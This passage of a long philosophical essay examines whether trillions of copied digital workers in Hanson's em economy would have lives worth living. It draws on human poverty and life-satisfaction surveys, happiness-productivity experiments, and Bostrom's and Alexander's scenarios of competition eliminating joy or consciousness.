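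Even an enslaved worker could have a good life by some standards, so it matters whether the objection is that her life is bad or that someone has wronged her. Bradley and Saad show that someone can wrong you and still leave you better off, using the example of a burglar who steals your philosophy books and leaves more than enough money to replace them. This is their answer to the defence that Emma's life is good on balance and that she would not have existed without her training. They doubt that her life is good, because deception deprives her of knowledge and real relationships. But they argue that even if her life were good, that would not be enough to justify what her makers did to her.

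Conversely, copies could have bad lives even if nobody had cheated or coerced them. A volunteer might understand what copying involves, agree to it freely and receive everything she was promised. Her copies might still be miserable because she misjudged how the work would feel.

Someone who thinks that only welfare affects how good a world is will count a trillion contented servants, all glad to be alive, in its favour, even if their makers wronged them. Someone else may think that each wrong also makes the world worse. On that view, if a year of life is worth 2 points to each servant and the wrong done to her that year counts as −3, the same trillion servants make the world worse by a trillion points a year.

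## What human poverty and long working hours can tell us

Nobody can survey digital workers yet, but most humans who ever lived were poor, and many worked very hard. Hanson appealed to those lives in his online discussion with Armstrong, saying it sounded as though Armstrong thought the typical human life in history wasn't worth living and would prefer that such people had never existed. Hanson reasoned that Armstrong presumably valued his own life, so he must see people like himself as rare exceptions, and might be unsure whether his existence justified all his ancestors' suffering.

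This is a strong argument against condemning the digital workers' lives only because the workers are poor. If living near subsistence were enough to make a life bad, nearly all human lives before about 1800 would have been bad. Few people believe that of their own ancestors, so most people who condemn the digital workers' lives need to point to something other than poverty, such as longer hours or the prospect of deletion.

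Armstrong's preference for better lives over more lives answers Hanson's charge, because someone can prefer ten people with a welfare of 8 to a hundred with a welfare of 1 and still think a life at 1 is worth living. But this preference is no reason to think the digital workers' lives would be bad for them.

Another reply in the discussion was that a moral theory has to be consistent only about the future, so it doesn't need to cover whether our ancestors should have existed. But digital workers would live in the future, so the theory would still have to apply to them.

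A critic can also accept Hanson's conclusion and say that most past lives were bad. Whether that is plausible depends on what those lives were like.

### Living standards before 1800

In *The Logic of the Malthusian*, a chapter of *A Farewell to Alms*, the economic historian Gregory Clark argues that people in the farming societies of 1800 were on average no better off than their remote ancestors, and perhaps worse off, because population growth had cancelled the gains from better technology. In the 1790s, the families of English farm labourers ate about 1,500 kilocalories per person per day, compared with a median of about 2,300 in the foraging and simple farming societies that anthropologists have studied more recently.

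The book's opening chapter, which also circulates as *Text for class 3* (2022), puts life expectancy at 30 to 35 years both in 1800 and among hunter-gatherers. Such a low average mostly reflects deaths in childhood. If 40% of children died at an average age of two and everyone else lived to 52, life expectancy would be 32. Hanson's workers would resemble the adults, and someone could think that most adults had good lives even if they thought the lives of the children who died were bad.

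Living near subsistence also did not always mean living close to starvation. In Clark's account, subsistence is the income at which births equal deaths, and it varied widely. Around 1800, a labourer's daily wage bought 21 pounds of wheat in Amsterdam but the equivalent of 4.5 pounds in Kyoto. Polynesians before European contact were tall and seem to have worked little. Clark suggests they lived so well because infanticide, war and human sacrifice kept their numbers down.

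This weakens Hanson's comparison, because some of our ancestors lived well above the bare minimum only because so many others died. Digital workers multiply by copying, so their pay could fall much closer to the minimum without anyone starving. But a digital worker earning the minimum would be healthy and comfortable, unlike a peasant living on it.

Historians disagree about how complete the Malthusian trap was. In *Tuesday Economic Growth Blogging*, the economist Brad DeLong accepts that it was real for necessities but not for technology, luxuries or culture. Others think England slowly grew richer for centuries before 1800. But even perfect records of wages and diets could not show whether a peasant who was often hungry was glad to be alive.

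### How poor people rate their lives today

The Gallup World Poll asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder, where 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst. In *International evidence on happiness and social media*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) averaged the answers from 2023 to 2025. The average was 7.8 in Finland, 4.5 in India, 3.3 in Malawi and 1.4 in Afghanistan.

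Whether these are good lives depends on the zero point. If it is 2.58, the weighted average of the survey estimates, only Afghanistan out of 147 countries has an average below it. If it is 5.30, one of the two high estimates, 53 countries do. Few of these zero-point estimates use the ladder, so even this comparison is rough.

Survey data don't suggest that lives suddenly become good above some income. *What do poor people think about poverty?* (Our World in Data, 2017) charts earlier Gallup data in which people in poorer countries tend to be less satisfied with their standard of living, with no sharp change at any poverty line. Earning 10% rather than 1% above running cost might therefore matter to a digital worker, but probably not because it lifts her across a threshold.

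Income may also matter less than the gap between Finland and Malawi suggests. Estimates by Helliwell and colleagues imply that a country with ten times the income of another would score only about 0.7 points higher if the two had the same levels of health, social support, freedom, generosity and corruption. Much of the remaining gap is associated with other things that richer countries tend to have, such as longer healthy lives.

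People with very little money can rate their lives highly. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,966 interviews at 19 sites in 18 countries, mostly with farmers, herders, fishers and foragers. Only 64% of the households received any cash during the study. The researchers estimated wealth from the market price of goods such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes. They also asked people how satisfied they were with their lives from 0 to 10, and the average score was 6.8, with site averages from 5.1 to 8.6.

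This table sets seven of the sites beside their countries' ladder scores.

| Site | Value of goods per person | Life satisfaction at the site | National ladder score, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $4 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Illizi, Algeria | $24 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| Turkana, Kenya | $43 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Mafia Island, Tanzania | $117 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| Juruá River, Brazil | $232 | 8.4 | 6.6 |
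| Western highlands, Guatemala | $560 | 8.6 | 6.5 |
| Ordos Desert, China | $4,376 | 5.3 | 6.1 |

The very high scores did not come from the poorest places. The average score was 5.6 at the six sites where people owned less than $50 of goods each, and 7.9 at the eight sites where they owned between $150 and $1,300. All the sites that scored above 8 are in Latin America, where Helliwell and colleagues find that countries score about half a point higher than their circumstances predict. So the study shows that people can be very satisfied with little money, but it gives weaker evidence that people with almost nothing can be.

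Another important difference is that these communities get much of their food and fuel directly from land, forests and rivers, so they can be short of cash and still have enough to live on. A digital worker would have to buy or rent everything she runs on.

Smaller studies suggest the same thing. *Subjective Happiness Among Polish and Hadza People* cites fieldwork in which Inuit, Maasai and Amish people reported generally high happiness, with the most traditional Maasai group the most satisfied. In *Happy just because*, which covers three Indigenous societies, average satisfaction was only slightly above neutral, and satisfied people often couldn't give a detailed reason. If humans are mildly content by default, a faithful copy of a human brain would probably be too, at least until somebody altered it.

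### Years of life against years of poverty

Another way to judge how bad poverty is for people is to ask what they would give up to avoid it. Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025), in *For Shorter or Poorer*, surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents imagined that they had a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would leave them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives.

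The researchers used the answers to estimate θ, the share of a year's value that someone loses by being poor:

θ = [u(not poor) − u(poor)] / [u(not poor) − u(dead)]

Here u is the value of a year in each condition. If being dead counts as zero, a year in poverty is worth 1 − θ of an ordinary year. Suppose someone with ten ordinary years left refuses a drug that would give them 15 years in poverty instead. The 15 poor years must be worth less to them than the ten ordinary ones, so θ must be more than a third.

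The average θ across answers was 0.71, which makes a poor year worth 29% of an ordinary one. The median was 0.95, which makes it worth only 5%. Nigerians had the lowest average, 0.56, so they valued poor years the most. The share of respondents with no interest in the drug rose from 8% when it was free to 53% when taking it meant poverty. In a separate question, two-thirds thought that most people in their country would rather die at 50 without ever being poor than live in poverty to 75.

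Taken literally, these answers imply that life in poverty is barely worth living. But most respondents were not poor and had to imagine poverty. Decerf and colleagues showed some of them photographs of poor households, which made little difference to their answers, but photographs can't show how people adapt to poverty over many years.

The poverty lines also varied widely, from about $950 per person per year in Nigeria to $16,800 in the United States. Americans still valued a year below their line at only about a quarter to a third of an ordinary year. Even allowing for lower prices in Nigeria, this suggests that many were thinking about how far they would fall, and perhaps how it would affect their families, as well as about going without food or shelter.

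The first emulations would have had such a fall, since Hanson expects them to be copies of unusually successful people who would remember being rich. Workers copied from later emulations might remember little except living on low wages.

The study also could not have found that poor lives are bad overall. Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead, because they think governments can't treat a poor person's death as an improvement. Respondents who said life in poverty would not be worth living therefore count as valuing it at zero, even if they meant something worse.

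### Why the findings conflict

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions. People answering the ladder question compare their lives with the best possible one, which may prompt them to think of richer people. A question about satisfaction prompts that comparison less directly. Galbraith and colleagues note that when earlier surveys used both questions in the same countries, satisfaction scores were 0.3 to 0.6 points higher than ladder scores, and the gap was larger at low incomes. In the most recent data, the gap averages one point. This could explain much, but not all, of the difference between the sites and their countries in the table above.

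Rating your life highly is also different from feeling happy during it. Helliwell and colleagues find that richer countries score higher on the ladder, but income doesn't significantly predict how often people laughed, enjoyed themselves or did something interesting the day before. Having someone to count on and feeling free to choose what to do with your life predict both ladder scores and these good experiences. So a hedonist should worry less about digital workers' low pay than the ladder scores suggest, and more about their friendships and freedom.

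People also get used to their circumstances. Alexander's *The Price Of Glee In China* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) used 15 years of survey data to show that happiness in China had not risen to match the country's escape from poverty. The puzzle is smaller now, since Helliwell and colleagues list China among the countries whose ladder scores have risen most since 2006–2010. If people do adapt, they may come to feel better about being poor, or they may feel the same and lower their standard for what deserves a 6 on the ladder. Only the first kind of adaptation would make a poor digital worker's life better.

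Different societies may also use the scale differently. At Galbraith's site in Ghana, 174 people's answers averaged 5.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so nearly everyone must have answered 5 or 6. Their lives may have been very similar, or they may have thought a number near the middle was the polite reply. Cold Takes' *Hunter-gatherer happiness* raises a similar doubt about a survey in which hunter-gatherers averaged 5.83 on a 7-point scale, equivalent to about 8 out of 10. The score seems so high that it may reflect how people understood the survey.

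Galbraith and colleagues checked for such effects and found none that were statistically significant. But the four sites where interviewers gave examples of good and bad lives averaged 5.8, compared with 7.1 at the other 15. With so few sites, a test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

### Long hours and lost leisure

Hanson's typical worker would be busier than almost any group of humans on record. The first three rows of this table come from Clark's book, and the last assumes that the worker never takes a day off.

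| Group | What counts as work | Hours per day | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men in foraging and simple farming societies (median) | Getting food, preparing it and caring for children | 5.9 | 2,150 |
| Workers in London, 1800 | Paid work | 9.1 | 3,300 |
| British men aged 16 to 64, 2000 | Paid work, study, housework, child care, shopping and commuting | 8.8 | 3,200 |
| Hanson's typical emulation | Paid work | 12 | 4,380 |

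The emulation works twice as long as the forager, but only about three hours a day longer than the modern British man, counting the cooking, cleaning and commuting that an emulation doesn't need to do. An emulation who sleeps for eight hours has four left for leisure, while a short-lived copy has none.

There is much less evidence about how so much work would affect someone's welfare. *Leaving the labor market* compares people's satisfaction before and after different kinds of retirement. After early retirement, satisfaction with leisure rose by 0.54, but satisfaction with life as a whole rose by only 0.18. After mandatory retirement, leisure satisfaction rose almost as much, but the change in life satisfaction was too small to distinguish from zero. People seem to value extra leisure more when they choose it, though those forced to retire also became less satisfied with their incomes, which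 could explain the difference.

Extraverts gained less from early retirement, and someone one unit higher on the study's extraversion scale gained nothing on average. That fits the idea that some people would lose little by working nearly all the time. But these retirees gave up ordinary jobs late in life, so we may learn very little from them about working 84-hour weeks for a subjective century.

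Clark also argues that longer hours do not make people richer in the long run in a Malthusian economy, and this applies quite directly to digital workers. The extra output supports a larger population until each person has the same yearly income as before and less free time. Clark therefore thinks that religious bans on working on the Sabbath and holy days made people better off.

A similar rule could protect digital workers' leisure even at subsistence. If the law limited every mind to eight hours' work in 24, employers would have to pay enough for those eight hours to cover the cost of running the mind all day. There would be fewer workers, but each would have more free time. The rule would also have to cover short-lived copies, or employers would replace these workers with copies that never rest.

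### Which harms of poverty would carry over

Hanson's workers would be free of hunger, cold, pain and sickness, but someone would have to arrange this. A copied brain would still contain the circuits that produce hunger and pain, so it would need to be given the signals of a full stomach and a healthy body. Providing them would cost very little, and a worker who feels starved is unlikely to do good work.

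Mental illness is harder to remove. An emulation of someone prone to depression would be prone to it too, and so would each of a billion copies. Employers would probably avoid copying people who were visibly ill, but if a problem appeared only after 50 subjective years of work, a whole clan might already share it.

New digital workers would be copies of adults, so few would experience the death of a child, which must have been among the worst experiences in most past societies. Most would also miss the pleasures of raising a child. Exhaustion might be rare too, since employers could start each shift with a copy that had just slept.

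Removing all these harms does not by itself make a life good. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, one participant told Hanson that the benefit of escaping hunger and cold is limited, and that luxurious surroundings can add only so much pleasure. Another answered that people mainly need something to be enthusiastic about. If that is right, a comfortable worker who has lost interest in her job could still have a poor life.

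Digital workers would probably still face insecurity, but in another form. A peasant who lost a harvest could starve, while a digital worker who lost her job could run more slowly or wait in storage. Her clan might also insure its members against bad luck. This would work well if members lost their jobs at different times, since a thousand employed plumbers could easily support ten unemployed ones. It would fail if a new tool made every copy of the same plumber obsolete in the same week. That is more likely to happen to a clan than to a village, because clan members have the same skills.

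Digital workers could have less control over their lives than people in many poor communities do today. A fisherman with little cash may still decide when to go out and when to go home, but a digital worker who stops for an hour still has to pay for that hour. Based on estimates in Helliwell and colleagues, if the share of people satisfied with their freedom fell from 90% to 50%, a country's ladder score would fall by about 0.6 points, as much as if income fell to an eighth of its level. These are correlations between countries, so they don't prove that losing freedom would make anyone that much less satisfied, but they suggest that looking only at wages would be a mistake.

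Social support is even more strongly associated with ladder scores, and digital workers might do well on this measure. The survey asks whether people have relatives or friends they can count on in trouble, and a close-knit clan would supply plenty. But workers who hardly ever have time to see anyone might still have very little company.

The effect of low rank on well-being is harder to predict. Most workers would be poor compared with biological humans and the owners of the hardware, but nearly everyone they met would earn about as much as they did. They would also know that employers had picked the human they were copied from out of billions of people. They might be quite content if they compared themselves with their neighbours rather than with a remembered life as, say, a famous surgeon.

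Surveys of human poverty can't show how much the threat of being switched off would trouble digital workers, because few humans have lived with anything like it. The poor have often faced early death, but not at a time that depended on an employer's budget.

### How good or bad the lives might be

Excluding Afghanistan, average life ratings among the poor groups in these surveys range from about 3.3 in Sierra Leone and Malawi to 8.6 in the Guatemalan highlands. A year of life at those levels is worth between +0.7 and +6.0 points if the zero point is 2.58, and between −2.0 and +3.3 if it is 5.30. For a trillion workers, the total would range from a loss of two trillion points a year to a gain of six trillion.

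The evidence counts against assuming that poverty would make nearly all the workers miserable. Many people with few possessions say they are satisfied with their lives, and digital workers would escape several of the harms that make human poverty so bad. But the evidence supports only a loose expectation that the workers' lives would be mildly good, and only if they are psychologically close to humans. We can infer almost nothing from it about minds built from scratch.

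Even for emulations, human averages could mislead, because nearly all the workers would be copies of very few people. In Galbraith's data, household wealth explained only about 5% of the differences in satisfaction between individuals, so who gets copied may matter more than what they earn. Suppose humans living under these conditions would rate their lives at 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. For the same pay, a trillion workers would rate their lives at 7 if the people employers copied were one standard deviation more satisfied than average, and at 3 if those people were one standard deviation less satisfied.

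## Whether competition would favour happy, joyless or unconscious workers

Employers would choose which people to copy based on their output, so the copies' happiness would depend partly on whether productive people tend to be happy. Competition would continue to shape the copies after that. It might keep them cheerful, leave them conscious but joyless, or replace them with unconscious workers.

### Whom employers would copy

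Hanson expects selection to produce contented workers. According to *Book Review*, he thinks those who get no leisure will mostly be copies of people who like working hard and don't miss leisure. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thought it unclear whether emulations would be happy working all the time. Selection would favour people who like work, and injuries and some other causes of unhappiness would disappear, but much depends on whether happiness helps anyone work harder.

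A simple model shows how much. Assume that satisfaction and productivity both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. If people's average satisfaction is m, with a standard deviation of s, then people who are k standard deviations more productive than average will have an average satisfaction of

m + r × k × s

The 1,000 most productive of eight billion people would be about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. With an average satisfaction of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, as in the example of workers who differ in how satisfied they are, the results are:

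| Correlation between satisfaction and productivity | Average satisfaction of the 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3.9 |
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 8.2 |

A correlation too weak to notice in an office could therefore shift the welfare of a trillion workers by a full point in either direction. But nobody knows whether a correlation among ordinary people would hold at that extreme. Some of the best surgeons, for example, may owe their success to anxiety or to being unable to stop working.

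### Studies of happiness and productivity

There is good evidence that improving people's mood makes them work harder, at least briefly. In experiments with more than 700 people, Oswald, Proto and Sgroi (2015), in *Happiness and Productivity*, found that the happier groups were about 12% more productive. Sgroi (2015), in a briefing also called *Happiness and Productivity*, describes the method. Students at Warwick University had ten minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, for 25p per correct answer. Before starting, some watched ten minutes of comedy, which raised their happiness by about one point on a 7-point scale. The rest watched a calm film or nothing.

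In the first experiment, with 276 students, the comedy group got over 10% more sums right. They attempted more sums but were no more accurate, so the gain came from effort. The effect was about as large for strong students as for weak ones. In another experiment, with 148 students, the researchers gave half of them chocolate, fruit and drinks worth about two dollars each, and output rose by almost 20%. Some of that rise might have come from feeding hungry students, but the comedy clip raised output without any food.

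The researchers also looked at students who had suffered a bereavement or a serious illness in the family. These students were less happy and less productive for about two years. For this comparison the researchers could not assign people to groups at random, and grief may disrupt work in ways that have little to do with mood.

Bellet, De Neve and Ward, in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?* (2019), found a similar effect in real jobs. They asked sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centres to report their happiness every week for six months, and matched the answers to sales records. Making a sale can cheer people up, so they used only the changes in mood linked to local weather. Staff sold more in happier weeks because they made more calls per hour and turned more of them into sales. The University of Oxford described the result as a 13% gain in productivity.

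An effect of that size could determine which workers survive in Hanson's economy. Suppose a digital lawyer costs $5 an hour to run and cheerful lawyers earn $5.50, a margin of 10%. If cheerfulness adds 12% to output, a gloomy lawyer's work is worth $4.91 an hour, less than she costs to run. Employers would have to make her cheerful or stop running her.

These studies compare people in a better mood with similar people in a worse mood, or the same people across moods. An employer choosing whom to copy would compare different people, and a naturally gloomy mathematician may still outperform a naturally cheerful one. Also, nobody in the studies worked 12 hours a day for decades, and a comedy clip may do little to improve the mood of someone who has seen it 1,000 times.

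The finding about effort may also matter more than the 12%. If happiness raises output only by making people try harder, employers could do without it once they found another way to increase effort. The British Telecom result is a little more encouraging, since happier staff also sold more per call, perhaps because customers could hear that they were happier. But a worker could learn to sound cheerful without being happy, and many jobs involve no customers.

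### Editing the workers

Alexander thinks that employers would soon stop relying on natural enthusiasm. People already take stimulants to concentrate, and the main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. An emulation has no body to damage, an engineer could apply a stimulant's effect to one small region of the brain, and a saved copy could replace any mind that went wrong. A worker who started thinking about philosophy instead of a contract would get a larger dose. Alexander expects employers to remove sexual desire almost immediately, and notes that a high dose of an existing antidepressant can do this.

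Alexander worries most about control of the brain's reward centres. If workers controlled their own, they could feel wonderful whenever they liked, and questions about leisure would hardly matter. If employers had control, they could make a worker want nothing except to do her current task. He considers this worse than slavery, and sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such workers and a world of machines.

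Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that this underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks restore performance even in highly motivated people. A wandering mind finds problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to the task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people form and keep such relationships. He added that Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is just the sort of person employers in an em economy would want to copy unchanged.

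However, copying weakens the argument about breaks. *Book Review* quotes Hanson's estimate that mental performance falls by about 0.1% per minute of work and recovers by 1% per minute of rest. An hour's work thus lowers performance by 6%, and six minutes' rest restores it. But a copy that ends after an hour needs no break. The rest of Hanson's reply holds up better, since a copy that must notice a mistake in a lease still needs a mind that can wander.

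Finding out which habits are dispensable would be very profitable. A commenter under Hanson's post imagined researchers who modify an emulation to do the same work with 10% less processing and charge 5% of its wages for the licence. A lawyer who cost $5 an hour would then cost $4.75 including the fee, and her copies could take over the whole profession. The research might not take long, because researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would get through ten years' work in less than four calendar days.

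Hanson claims only that thoughtless workers would not be the most productive early in the em era, and he offers no assurances about the long term. He and Alexander may therefore both be right, but about different parts of the era.

It could also be hard to tell whether workers who seemed content really were. Writing about present-day AI, Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the ordinary choices developers make when they build a system can create or suppress the signs people use to judge its welfare, and that no independent test can show whether a measure of its welfare is right. A newly copied emulation would be easier to judge, but each edit would make it less like its original. An employer who wanted cheerful workers might pay for edits that changed what they said without changing how they felt.

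### Bostrom's mindless outsourcers

Bostrom described the later stages of this process in his 2004 paper. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution has produced ever more valuable forms of life and will probably continue to do so. He pointed out that past success may have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, anyone able to wonder about this would be living on one of the others. Even if past progress was close to inevitable, the conditions that rewarded it could change.

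In his first scenario, neuroscientists learn to separate the parts of an uploaded mind that do different jobs, and to connect them to parts of other minds. An upload stops doing her own arithmetic because she can rent a better arithmetic module by the second. She hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and an executive module to read her goals and manage her life. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, so there is pressure to standardise. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they cost more to run and gradually lose their place in the economy.

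Competition may eventually leave nobody conscious. Most of us don't believe that a company feels anything apart from what the people in it feel, and we don't think a surgeon harms anyone by removing a diseased part of a brain to help the rest. A network of rented modules might be like a company with no people in it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom later compared such a civilisation to a Disneyland without children. Alexander's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) quotes the passage, which describes a society of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit".

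Bostrom admits that modules may work best in bundles about the size of a human mind. A mathematics module might need a particular language module, and both might need a particular executive module. But he sees no good reason to be confident of this, because the human brain evolved under limits that don't apply to software. Brains can't copy their parts or send large amounts of data to one another.

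### All work and no fun

In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers stay conscious but have nothing to enjoy. The most competitive way of life is constant, intense and repetitive work, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

People might hope that activities such as joking and singing would survive because they have survived so far. Many biologists explain them partly as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow and carry it, and wit may similarly show that a person is intelligent. If that is why we joke and sing, future minds that need to demonstrate their abilities might do so too.

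Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need because they reproduce by copying. Direct inspection may also take fewer resources than display. Banks already prefer to see an applicant's accounts rather than an expensive watch, and an auditor who could examine a mind's code would not need to judge it by its humour. Even if display survived, it might not be worth having. Rival chiefs among some peoples of the American Northwest, for example, destroyed their own property at ceremonies to show how much they could afford to lose.

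Auditing would not remove every reason for play. A joke can put a client at ease as well as show that the teller is clever, and children and scientists learn by playing. But these uses protect play only where it is the cheapest way to get the result.

In his 2014 essay, Alexander was more certain than Bostrom about where this leads. He thought that Malthusian competition, combined with the ability to edit minds, must strip away everything that does not directly add to output. Agents that gave up income on principle would lose out to those that did not, until only a mass of tiny, fast agents acting on reflex remained. He offered a faint hope, which he labelled crackpottery, that patterns in all this economic activity might begin to copy themselves and evolve, as life arose from chemistry, and eventually become conscious.

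### An economy that serves no one

In *Book Review*, Alexander describes a similar decline in companies, using the example of a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to drive her child to football. The firm then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with software and robots, and each step raises its profits. A fund run by software buys its shares. Finally, the firm sells its batteries only for trucks that carry raw materials to other firms like itself. Such an economy could mine, build, fight wars and settle other planets without benefiting anyone.

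Many readers doubted this, and in *Ascended Economy?* Alexander conceded much of their case. The first firms must sell to humans, the next to firms that sell to humans, and so on. Humans also provide the original capital, so every chain of ownership should end with a person. Even a very long supply chain would then exist because a person wanted something.

He still saw ways the link could break. One firm might make mining robots from steel while another used the robots to mine steel, and the two could trade forever whether or not anyone else wanted either product. He mentioned two pricing programs that accidentally bid a book about fly genetics up to more than $20 million. Each firm in a long chain might also serve its customer slightly wrongly. If each firm preserved 99% of what the next one wanted, 37% would survive a chain of 100 firms. If each preserved 95%, less than 1% would survive.

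The ownership argument seems stronger to me for a short em era, because accidental loops need time and resources to grow, and human owners could object to firms that waste their money. But their objections would protect only their own interests, and shareholders who got everything they wanted might not know whether the workers were happy, miserable or unconscious.

### Why feeling might survive

Feelings may help minds cope with situations nobody planned for. Fear, boredom and curiosity direct a person's attention without needing a rule for every case. If that flexibility depends on feeling, employers who removed feeling from their workers would also lose the flexibility.

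The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested that a superintelligent AI might not be conscious, because people seem to need conscious effort mainly for things they find hard, and a superintelligence would find everything easy. Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, thinks this underestimates competition. A superintelligence that wants a piece of land may have to take it from another superintelligence, which is not easy. Competition may therefore keep consciousness useful, whereas Bostrom fears that competition will eliminate it.

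But a task can be hard without requiring the worker to feel anything. Language models already do a lot of flexible work, and the Digital Consciousness Model rated those of 2024 much less likely to be conscious than chickens. If that is roughly right, feeling is only one way of doing such work, and perhaps not the cheapest.

Selection could also favour some good traits. Schwitzgebel notes that evolution often rewards cooperation, and that it might favour loyalty, benevolence and artistic taste. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, weighs such arguments against the case of wild animals, in which evolution arguably produced more suffering than happiness. Anthis adds that builders could perhaps leave out the capacity to suffer wherever a job doesn't need it. That would prevent misery, but it could also produce Bostrom's uninhabited world.

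Happy minds could also survive without earning their keep if rich owners supported them. Someone who owned a fleet of joyless workers could spend the profits on copies of herself who did nothing but dance and read. With 1% of what it costs to run a trillion workers, owners could support ten billion such copies, more than one for every human now alive. The trillion workers would be no better off, however, and owners who spent their profits would grow poorer relative to those who reinvested them. A patient owner could reinvest everything until growth slowed, then start paying for leisure if she still wanted to.

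### Whether pleasure costs more than pain

Employers who use feelings to motivate workers need good work to feel better than bad work, but neither has to feel good. A lawyer whose bad, ordinary and excellent days feel like +2, +4 and +6 has the same incentives as one whose days feel like −2, 0 and +2. If strong feelings, good or bad, used extra computing power, employers would prefer the second arrangement because its feelings are weaker. Competition would then push average welfare towards zero. If strong feelings used no extra computing power, employers would have no financial reason to prefer either arrangement, and a small subsidy or a little kindness might be enough to make everyone's days good.

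Carl Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asked about an extreme case, in which someone designs hardware purely to produce as much pleasure or as much pain as possible. Let H be the pleasure that a unit of energy can produce and D the pain. If a civilisation spends energy E on pleasure and F on pain, the balance is

E × H − F × D

Shulman's default guess is that H equals D. Pain may seem stronger to us because evolution selected more strongly for it. An animal that suffers a fatal injury loses all its future offspring, while one act of mating adds a few at most. A designer who wanted to create intense pleasure would not be limited by these selection pressures.

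A commenter objected that a body can be broken in far more ways than it can be healthy, and that doctors find severe pain much easier to cause than intense pleasure. Shulman answered that evolution linked pain to damage because damage is easy to detect at a particular spot, and that an artificial mind need not copy that link. But an emulation does copy it, so any human tendency for pain to come more easily than pleasure will carry over to the workers until somebody edits them.

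Knutsson (2017) doubts that it means anything to compare the energy efficiency of, say, fear and pride, because nobody knows what a unit of either would be. He adds that even if hardware for pleasure and pain were equally efficient once built, hardware for pain might be easier to build. The Center for Reducing Suffering questions whether the best possible pleasure could match the worst possible suffering, since on some views pleasure is only relief from need and cannot exceed perfect contentment.

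The relative energy needed to produce pleasure and pain could matter more than people's intentions. If owners spent ten times as much energy on pleasure as on pain, and Shulman is right that equal amounts of each take equal energy, pleasure would outweigh pain by ten to one. With the same spending, pain would outweigh pleasure by two to one if it took only a twentieth as much energy to produce.

Most workers, however, would run on hardware designed for work. Another commenter expected competition to leave little energy for extreme happiness or extreme suffering, since minds that spend their resources on bliss don't multiply. He also warned that both might increase together, because where powerful groups care about happiness, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to create suffering.

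### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom considers two ways to keep eudaemonic agents in existence. One is to stop joyless competitors from arising. Software could prevent random copying errors almost completely, but new combinations of modules, or ordinary learning, could still produce a mind that cared only about growth. Preventing that might require banning all experimentation. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up leisure to multiply.

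The other is to change what succeeds. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and using the money to subsidise whole minds. If a whole mind does a job for $5 an hour, a tax of $1.50 would keep it employed where modules cost $4, because the tax would raise their cost to $5.50. Where modules cost $2, employers would still use them and pay the tax. This would preserve some whole minds while keeping most of the efficiency of outsourcing.

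He doubts that a free market would achieve this without help, even if most people wanted it. Property may not stay secure, and eudaemonic agents or their descendants may come to want other things. People would also leave it to others to pay. If a gift of $100 towards preserving such minds gave each of a million people a benefit worth one cent, the total benefit would be $10,000, but the giver's share would be one cent.

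A single country could pass the tax, but Bostrom thinks it would then lose ground to countries that didn't. How quickly would depend on how much the tax slowed its growth. If two regions started with equal output, and the untaxed one doubled its output every 28 days while the taxed one took 31, the taxed region would have 29% of total output after one year and 15% after two. A region that foresaw this decline might also abandon the tax early.

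Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control the process. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforced. He allows that a war between shifting alliances might also end with some eudaemonic agents on the winning side, and that they would stay safe if the winners could form a permanent alliance. But that alliance would also be a singleton, reached by a more dangerous route. He doesn't claim that the joyless scenarios are the most likely outcome, and he warns that a singleton could make oppression global and permanent.

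Schwitzgebel explains why a happy world would need such protection in his response to Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, which imagines a "plastic" world where technology can provide almost anything instantly. Evolution requires only that some things reproduce faster than others and pass on the traits that help them do so. Once one AI system can copy itself and keep its descendants similar, its lineage will grow until it meets limits, and even minds with no interest in reproducing will have to compete with it for resources. A world of engineered bliss is therefore unstable unless somebody controls copying. Schwitzgebel does see one advantage in competition, since minds with rivals would have something to strive for.

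### Caps on copying

In the lawyer example, lawyers earned $40 an hour when there were 4,000 of them and $5 when there were 256,000. If the law stopped copying at 4,000, a lawyer who cost $5 an hour to run could support herself with an eighth of the usual work. She could take breaks, do philosophy and keep a sense of humour, whether or not these made her more productive.

A cap on the number of digital workers would protect a worker only if she also had a right to keep her place. If employers could delete her and give her place to a more obedient mind, they would still select for obedience.

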